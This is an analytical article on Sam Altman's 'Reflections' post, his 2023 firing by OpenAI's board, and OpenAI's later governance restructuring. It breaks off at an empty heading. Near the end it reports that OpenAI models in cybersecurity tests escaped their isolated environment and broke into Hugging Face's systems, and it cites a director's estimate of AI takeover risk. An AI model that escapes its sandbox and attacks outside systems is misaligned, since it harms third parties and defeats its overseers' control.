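# Sam Altman's January 2025 Post "Reflections" and Its Claims About His Firing, OpenAI's Governance and AGI

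## The post and the firing it looks back on

*Reflections* is a personal essay that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published on his blog on 5 January 2025. OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release on 30 November 2022 started the present boom in artificial intelligence. Much of the essay is about the company's growth and the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Altman and he won his job back. The rest is about the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

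Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* dates the post to Sunday, while The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* dates it to Monday. Altman ends the post by thanking Josh Tyrangiel, who had just interviewed him for Bloomberg, "for sort of prompting this". But OpenAI's press team had proposed the interview, as a chance to go over the past two years and "clarify a few things".

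### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a profit-making subsidiary that could take outside investment. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and any further returns belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter, a public statement of principles, came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.

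The charter contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against a later plan to restructure OpenAI, quotes as evidence of what the founders intended. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, but OpenAI's directors owed it to a charitable mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. They could in principle make a decision that was terrible for investors and still be doing their job.

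Altman himself recommended this arrangement to Congress in written testimony that June, saying that it kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that the nonprofit fully controlled the business, that most directors were independent and held no equity, and that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". He added that Microsoft, which had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in January, had no seat on the board and did not control the company. Five months later, the directors used their power under this structure to fire him.

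There were six of them by then. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Several earlier directors had left and nobody had taken their places. Since OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, four votes were enough. Altman thus held two positions at once. He ran the company, and he also belonged to the body whose job was to oversee him. (The arrangement has since changed: under the structure that OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out, the business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, still under the nonprofit's control.)

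### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever texted Altman asking to talk at noon the next day. Brockman described what followed in a public post, reprinted in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). Altman joined a video call with the whole board except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Brockman got a text too, and at 12:23 a link to a separate call, where he learned that he was losing his board seat. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's biggest backer, found out about a minute before the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

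The board gave one reason for the firing in its public statement, which OpenAI (2023) posted on its website. After a "deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered their ability to exercise their responsibilities, but they gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also wrote that Brockman would stay on as an employee, but Brockman quit that evening.

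On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose timeline RTÉ carried, that some employees were already thinking of leaving unless Altman was back by the end of the weekend.

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November for talks. Murati, who had been chief executive for two days, tried to rehire him, as Fortune (2023) recounted. That night the directors turned Altman down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a text exchange from the days of the ouster, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, Fortune (2026) reported,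 "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became public in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, and that colleagues could join them. The offer gave OpenAI's employees more leverage, because those who resigned would now have a job waiting at Microsoft. On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match their pay (Tech Brew, 2023).

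The staff letter began circulating on Monday 20 November. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," the signatories wrote to the directors, as quoted in the Sun Journal. They said they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* counted nearly 500 signatures. Later reports gave more than 700 from a staff of about 770, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the figure at 747 by the end of the day. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody has seriously disputed that the great majority of staff signed.

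According to the AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the letter's signatories alleged that OpenAI's executives had urged the directors to step down for the sake of stability, and that the directors had replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The staff offered this as evidence that the directors were unfit. Yet the alleged reply is close to what the 2019 paperwork provides for. The nonprofit existed to make AGI go well, and the company was a means to that end. This doesn't settle whether destroying OpenAI would have helped humanity, and the employees plainly thought it would not.

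Sutskever, who had delivered the news to Altman on Friday, signed the demand for the board's resignation on Monday while still a director himself. He also wrote publicly that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. Sources told Reuters that the remaining directors had approached the head of Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger and about taking the top job at OpenAI. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Shear, the new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

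Shortly after 10pm Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle for Sam to return" (quoted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*). The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat of the four who had voted for the firing. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at this point. Altman's return became formal on 29 November, when Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board. That day, Altman told Axios that the new directors' "highest priority" was to look at changes to the governance structure, including whether a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI.

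### What Altman wrote

By January 2025 the new directors had been in charge for over a year. Altman opens *Reflections* by describing how OpenAI was "a quiet research lab" in 2022 before ChatGPT set off "a growth curve like nothing we have ever seen". He writes that he and his colleagues had to build a company almost from scratch, with no handbook, and that in such conditions "conflicts and misunderstanding abound". He then turns to the firing. This order presents it as the worst of many difficulties during a fast expansion, which is one possible account of what happened and the one kindest to everyone involved.

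The passage on the firing is brief. Altman was in a hotel room in Las Vegas when he "got fired by surprise on a video call", and the board published its statement right after the call ended. He remembers a "fog of war" in which nobody could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. He calls the event "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wishes he had done things differently, and would like to believe he is a better leader now. He says he has learned the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience", and he thanks the people who worked together to build "a stronger system of governance for OpenAI".

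Altman goes on to thank others, and in a long footnote he thanks two friends, Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor, and Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb. He is "reasonably confident" that the company would have collapsed without them. He writes that they worked day and night, used their networks and stopped him from making several mistakes. Fast Company Middle East called the footnote the longest part of the post and suggested that the two men may have helped to rally employees and investors against the board. Altman does not say this, but he writes that he is sure they did many things he doesn't know about.

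Altman then turns to how the company has changed. Weekly users had grown from about 100 million to more than 300 million since the firing. Many senior people had left, including Sutskever and Murati. He attributes this to growth, writing that teams turn over as companies scale and "interests naturally diverge". He names none of the people who left and does not consider whether some of them objected to how he ran OpenAI. He explains criticism in a similar way, writing that people attack whichever company is in the lead, especially when they are trying to compete with it. He also admits that the founders did not foresee the need to build products or the need for "such a crazy amount of capital". The admission about products is fair, since in 2019 OpenAI was still telling the public that it would focus exclusively on developing new technology and not on commercial products.

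Altman restates OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly powerful systems gradually so that society has time to adapt and researchers can learn from how people use them. He made the same case to the Senate in 2023, and in the post he calls this approach the best way to make an AI system safe.

Near the end, in the post's best-known sentence, Altman writes that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He adds that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce. His goal beyond AGI is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, which he expects to speed up scientific discovery enormously. He grants that this sounds like science fiction. He concludes that, given what is at stake,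 "OpenAI cannot be a normal company".

### What he left out

Altman writes in *Reflections* that nobody could get a satisfactory answer about why he was fired, but he leaves out the reason the directors gave publicly, which was his alleged lack of candour. He has a point that a single sentence without examples is a poor explanation for removing the head of one of the world's most prominent companies. Still, the board did give a reason, and it concerned his own conduct.

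Altman also leaves out the directors' names, which was a choice, because he had named them before. In his message to staff on his formal return, which he and Taylor published in November 2023, he wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and bore him "zero ill will", and he also thanked D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Shear, according to People Matters' *OpenAI has a new board; Sam Altman resumes CEO role*. In the 2025 post he called the directors "well-meaning people", while he gave Conway and Chesky several paragraphs. Under oath in May 2026 he was harsher, and called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though they can both be true. His feelings may have changed, or he may have been less guarded in court.

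Short summaries of the essay often omit two words that count in Altman's favour, "myself included". Elektor's *ChatGPT Milestone*, for instance, has him describing a "failure of governance by well-meaning people" without those words, which makes the sentence read as a judgment on the directors who fired him. He does not specify his own part in the failure, which could be anything from poor communication with the board to the conduct that the directors complained of. Still, he was a member of that board as well as its employee, and he counted himself among those who failed.

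Altman made three claims in the essay that later evidence can test. The first was that his firing was a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. Whether that is true depends heavily on what the directors knew and why they acted. The second was that OpenAI had since built a stronger system of governance. The third was that the company knew how to build AGI, though it had not yet done so and people disagreed about what the term meant.

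## Was the firing a failure of governance by well-meaning people?

Altman's phrase can mean at least three things. The directors may have had a decent reason to fire him but handled it badly. Or the structure may have been at fault, because the board could fire a chief executive but couldn't make the decision hold once staff and investors objected. Or Altman himself may have made oversight impossible by withholding information from the directors, in which case they were right to act, even if they did it clumsily. More than one of these can be true, but the blame falls differently in each, and the words "well-meaning people, myself included" fit the first two much better than the third.

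### The interview of the same day

Bloomberg published Tyrangiel's interview with Altman on the day Altman posted the essay, and Altman was much blunter in the interview than in the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of OpenAI who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted the interview at length and argued with it in *OpenAI #10*.

Altman was generous about the directors' motives, saying they had been "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI going wrong". He defended the much-mocked remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, calling it "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He said he disagreed with everything they had concluded and done but respected their conviction.

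Altman was much less kind about how the directors had negotiated. On the Saturday, two directors phoned him about coming back. He refused at first, then agreed on condition that the whole board quit, a demand he now wished he had not made. All through Sunday, by his account, the directors told him that the paperwork was nearly ready and that he was returning. That night they announced Emmett Shear as chief executive. Altman called this "real deception", a charge Quartz also highlighted from the interview. He also complained of an "old board member leaking fake news to the press", without saying which story was false. The essay includes none of this, even though Altman was accusing the directors of much the same thing they had accused him of.

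Mowshowitz thinks the charge of deception is wrong. Altman and his allies had set the board public deadlines, demanded that every director resign, and made it clear that OpenAI would fall apart otherwise. The directors could not meet those terms in time, so they appointed a temporary chief executive who was willing to arrange Altman's return and stepped aside within days. In his view, the directors intended to bring Altman back throughout.

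The claim about ultimatums is well supported. Altman admits to the demand that the whole board resign, and Reuters reported at the time that some employees were thinking of leaving if he was not back by the end of the weekend. The directors' intentions are harder to know, and Mowshowitz cites no document that shows them. They may have told Altman on Sunday afternoon that he was coming back, meant it, and changed their minds by evening. That would be poor negotiating under pressure, and would fit "a failure by well-meaning people" better than "deception".

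In the interview, Tyrangiel asked what the board had meant by "consistently candid". Altman conceded that he had "issues with various board members" over what he saw as conflicts or other problematic behaviour, and that these directors disliked how he "tried to get them off the board". He said he had learned from this.

One director may properly think that another has a conflict of interest and should go, but Altman was also the employee these directors supervised, and on a board of six any removal would have changed the balance. He did not say what methods he had used. He denied doing anything "sneaky", and said that at most, because OpenAI was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". Mowshowitz considers the denial plainly false and thinks Altman probably lied to directors about one another to engineer a majority. Even on the most innocent interpretation, Altman's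 remark comes close to the directors' own complaint, because they depended on him for their picture of the company and he agrees that it was incomplete.

### A dismissal without an explanation

The directors bungled the dismissal. They gave the public one sentence, told their main investor about a minute in advance, and chose an interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who wanted Altman to keep the job. In recorded testimony that the court in *Musk v. Altman* heard in May 2026, Murati said she had pressed directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also reports that the directors had come to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should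 go.

Oddly, the directors had plenty of material to show. At the request of fellow directors, Ilya Sutskever and like-minded colleagues had compiled some seventy pages of workplace messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reviewed these memos for an April 2026 article in The New Yorker, which Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks* quotes at length. One memo opens with a list of things that Altman allegedly did in "a consistent pattern", and the first item is "Lying". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Sutskever sent the material as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

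Mowshowitz attributes the directors' silence about the evidence to legal and other fears, and to a wish not to destroy OpenAI. If they did want to protect the company, their silence worked against that aim. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, most of them presumably without having seen any of the evidence.

So when Altman writes that "none of us" could get satisfactory answers, he is right about the staff, but the claim is weaker when applied to himself. Farrow and Marantz report a tense call after the firing on which the board pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the reporters that he did not recall the exchange, and he attributed the criticism to his having been too conflict-averse. One director took his answer to mean that he lied to people and was not going to stop. One sentence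 from a man who had just lost his job is weak evidence for that, and the people who reported the sentence are unnamed. But if the call went roughly as they describe, the directors did tell Altman what they held against him, which is more than an engineer with only the public statement had. He may still have found this unsatisfactory, since it is hard to answer an accusation of a "pattern" without particulars.

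By January 2025, Altman knew more about why he was fired than he had in November 2023. Helen Toner had publicly given her reasons in May 2024, and Altman himself told Bloomberg that his attempts to remove directors had caused some of the trouble. "Reflections" describes the confusion of November 2023 but mentions nothing he learned afterwards.

### Power on paper

The directors reinstated Altman because most of the staff were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. No court or regulator reversed the directors' decision. Meanwhile, Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco. He remembers telling his supporters to relax, but he also told The New Yorker that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

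Toner said an OpenAI lawyer also pressured her, telling her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately (Fortune, 2023). She maintained that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission". The lawyer's argument, as she recounts it, would suit an ordinary company better than one with OpenAI's charter, but being right about the charter did not persuade employees to stay.

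Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, covers her remarks at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. Its headline and opening say she thought OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned. In the words it quotes, she felt that she had to act quickly and that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not. She was acting to get him back, so the two versions mean much the same. People who help to end a crisis tend to rate its dangers highly, but the staff letter makes it credible that OpenAI was in danger of collapse if the board held firm.

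But the danger came largely from people who wanted Altman back. The claim that OpenAI would have collapsed without him is partly a claim about how much power he and his supporters had over the board that was meant to supervise him. Toner put some of the responsibility on Murati. In testimony quoted in the same Phoenix report, she said that Murati had been watching to see which side would prevail without realising that she was the one who would decide it. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had won Murati over beforehand, so it is difficult to separate bad handling from a weak structure. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati also argued at the conference that the AI industry has too few structural checks. This view is reasonable, but slightly awkward coming from someone who had helped to undo the use of such a check.

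Altman accepts at least some of the structural diagnosis. He told Bloomberg that parts of OpenAI's original conception "didn't work at all. Structure. All of that." Mowshowitz retorted that the nonprofit structure had not worked for Altman. Both men may be right. The directors could remove the chief executive only by risking the company, and more experienced directors would have faced the same choice.

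### The case against Altman

Toner set out her case on The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024. Her best-known complaint, which supplied the headline for Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, was that the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, supported her at the trial. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". (She works for Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit.)

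Altman told Bloomberg that he remembered the launch differently and had certainly not been telling people it would be "a huge deal". His account has some merit, because OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a demo and chief executives do not usually clear demos with the board. But in the same interview he said he had expected ChatGPT to do well and had "forced" colleagues to ship it when they thought it was not ready. A board charged with safety would probably have wanted to hear about that disagreement.

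The allegations about safety procedures are more serious. Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, quotes Toner as saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. The directors therefore had no way of knowing how well these worked. The New Yorker's reporting supplies two examples:

- Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. A director asked for the documentation, and the assurance turned out to be a misrepresentation, according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*.
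- As Tasha McCauley left a board meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours and had not mentioned it.

Toner also said that after she published a paper, Altman began "lying to other board members in order to push me off". His concession to Bloomberg confirms that he was trying to remove directors, but not that he lied. In October 2023, two executives brought the board screenshots of what they considered manipulation and lies. They spoke of "psychological abuse" and did not believe Altman would change, as Zeff (2024) reported from the same podcast. The directors fired him the next month.

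The directors had also discovered that when Altman became chief executive, he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three men confirmed this to The New Yorker, although Brockman called the agreement informal and Altman disputed the magazine's description of it as a deal for the job. The directors were understandably alarmed that two of his colleagues had a say over his position without the board's knowledge.

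Murati's evidence deserves particular weight, because she gave it under oath and had wanted Altman to stay. When lawyers asked whether he had been candid with her by autumn 2023, she said "Not always," according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. She also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him. Sutskever apparently described the same incident in his 2023 memos, writing that Murati checked with the general counsel, who was "confused where sam got that impression". The two accounts are not independent, since both depend on Murati, but the memos show that she did not come up with the story for the trial.

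Reports of Murati's testimony conflict on whom she accused of "creating chaos". Bensinger and Babu (2026), writing for Reuters, report that she meant Altman, but Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) applies the words to Musk. Reuters is very probably right, because Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, long before the events at issue, and Reuters quotes the phrase alongside her complaint about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

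Former directors told the court they had removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. None of this was a response to *Reflections*. Toner's podcast interview came out before the essay, and the trial witnesses were answering lawyers' questions about Musk's lawsuit.

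In that lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the charity's mission. He wanted damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business and the removal of both men. His lawyers raised the firing to attack Altman's honesty. The verdict was on Musk's claims, so it did not settle whether the four directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman, or whose account of the dismissal was true.

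There are reasons to treat this evidence with caution. Toner and McCauley are defending their own decision, while Sutskever and Murati have since founded AI companies of their own. Farrow and Marantz concede that the documents they saw contain no smoking gun. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the items are petty, such as contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. According to Fortune's summary (2024), the outside law firm that later investigated found a breakdown of trust but nothing that mandated Altman's removal. The directors could also exercise some oversight, since they did find things out from employees and by asking for paperwork. But if even half of the allegations are accurate, they could not rely on what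 their chief executive told them.

### What Altman has admitted since

In *Reflections* Altman wished only that he had "done things differently", but in April 2026 he named a fault and connected it to the board. The New Yorker's article came out on a Monday, and early that Friday someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He published a post about both that afternoon, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* recounts. He wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict averse", or of "handling myself badly" in his dispute with the former directors, which he admitted had left OpenAI in "a huge mess". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* also quotes an apology to people he had hurt.

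Conflict-aversion would explain a fair amount of what Murati and others described. A manager who hates disagreement may well tell two executives what each wants to hear, or offer both the same job, which the documents also allege. It is a much worse explanation for telling the board that a panel had approved a model when it had not, or for trying to remove several directors, which usually creates conflict.

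In court a month later, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied.

Altman's wording in "Reflections" is compatible with directors who botched the dismissal, a structure that failed them, and a chief executive who was hasty or evasive. It is not compatible with a chief executive who misled his board on purpose, unless "well-meaning" covers people who lie for ends they believe in. On the evidence so far, the directors handled the firing badly and the structure failed, and Altman's account is incomplete mainly about his own conduct. Whether he meant to deceive anyone is still in dispute. But the directors' public complaint was about his candour, and Murati, who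 wanted him to keep his job, has testified under oath that he made at least one untrue statement about a safety check, although he made it to her and not to the board.

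## Did OpenAI build a stronger system of governance?

Whether Altman was right to claim "a stronger system of governance" depends on the system's purpose. Experienced directors who get on with the chief executive are an improvement if the aim is to keep OpenAI from nearly collapsing again. Checking the chief executive, however, requires directors who could overrule or dismiss him and make the decision hold, and good relations are little evidence of that. Altman, whom the 2023 board had fired because it no longer trusted him, seems to have had stability in mind, since he wrote in the same passage that good governance "requires a lot of trust and credibility".

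### The new board and the December plan

In March 2024 OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board the same day. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Two more directors joined later that year: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

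This board clearly had more experience of running large organisations than the 2023 board, and Altman was the only OpenAI employee on it. Its independence was harder to judge. When OpenAI announced the March appointments, Mowshowitz counted Altman as "one very solid vote for Sam Altman" and tried to work out how the other members would vote in a future dispute.

OpenAI had also set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman at first led it with other directors, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*, so the chief executive was supervising his own company's safety work. By mid-September he had left, and Kolter became chair of the committee, which consisted of OpenAI directors. The Verge compared the new arrangement to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions, but pointed out that no member of that body sits on Meta's board of directors.

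On 27 December 2024, nine days before the post, OpenAI published a plan to restructure. Under the plan, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. When Altman thanked people for a stronger system of governance, his company was proposing to take away the nonprofit board's main power. He may have meant the people on the board rather than the legal structure, but Mowshowitz flatly disagreed with him either way.

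### The WilmerHale review

The new board's claim to have dealt with the past rests mostly on the WilmerHale review. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw it, and in December 2023 they chose WilmerHale partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin to carry it out, according to an update to the announcement by Altman and Taylor. The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They finished in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary but no report.

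OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review partly defends the 2023 board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their broad discretion. It found that they believed the firing would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) recounts. But WilmerHale also found that they had rushed, without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman answer their concerns.

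WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The finding clears him only of conduct that required dismissal, and a board may also dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him. The summary of the review describes a "loss of trust" but doesn't settle whether Altman had misled anyone.

Taylor nevertheless used the review against Helen Toner when she described the firing on a podcast in May 2024. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and cited the review's finding that the board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. This was accurate but did not address Toner's main complaint, which was about Altman's honesty with the directors. The same review had found that the board's public statement, which accused him of a lack of candour, gave its reasons accurately.

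That month Toner and Tasha McCauley also argued in The Economist that governments have to regulate AI companies because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in months of near-daily contact. Their account is evidence of how Altman treated the new board, with which he had good reason to be careful, but only weak evidence of how he behaved in 2023.

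Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous online summary of their article, adds that six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency. Altman told the magazine he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. An unnamed source called this "an absolute, outright lie" in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, who calls the investigation "mostly fake".

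That is too harsh for an inquiry that included dozens of interviews and made some findings in the old board's favour. But OpenAI's summary is consistent with the report that the lawyers delivered their findings orally. It describes several briefings to the committee of Taylor and Summers, followed by a recommendation to the full board, and mentions neither a written report nor a briefing for the other directors. OODAloop did write that the lawyers "submitted their report", but that may just be loose wording. If there is nothing in writing, a director who joined later would have to rely on other people's memories to learn what the lawyers had concluded about Altman.

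### What the charity kept

OpenAI dropped the December plan in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. It also had commercial reasons. In February, shortly after the board rejected a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from a group led by Elon Musk, Fortune (2025) reported that keeping some of the board's powers might help OpenAI fend off hostile bids. Critics objected in a follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain that directors of the new company would have no primary duty to the mission unless its founding certificate imposed one.

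OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, these directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its mission. Delaware's attorney general secured similar commitments before agreeing not to object to the restructuring, according to Delaware News (2025).

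Not For Private Gain compared the result with both the old structure and the December plan:

| | When Altman wrote the post | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing | Appointment of company directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
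| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| What is its financial stake? | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant for more |

The new arrangement is much stronger than the December plan but, on paper, weaker than the structure OpenAI had when Altman praised it. The foundation did get richer, with a 26% stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, after OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the stake shrank to about 22%. The foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Critics fear this gives the foundation a reason to favour speed.

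OpenAI calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It defends putting nearly the same people on both boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But the foundation is supposed to supervise the company, so most of its directors would be supervising themselves. Several also have business ties to OpenAI. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Their banks are OpenAI customers.

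The agreement with California required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the foundation's board. Its wording, "at least one current NFP director", suggests moving an existing director off the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new director in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. In the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), critics accept that this met the requirement but object that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

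Still, the new director, Paul Christiano, was a serious choice. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human intentions. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and he has done so. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November he said of some of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." He has no vote on the company's board, but he sits on the safety committee.

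Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had caused other delays by asking for more data, all without pushback. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, because a delay costs money. It also counts somewhat against the sweeping conclusion of *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that the leading AI companies have different legal structures but "all ultimately move to the beat of the market".

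The events of that summer are evidence against stronger governance. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required", and the company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee may well do more than outsiders can see, but its members are part-time directors who can only stop activities they hear about.

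### Why safety researchers left

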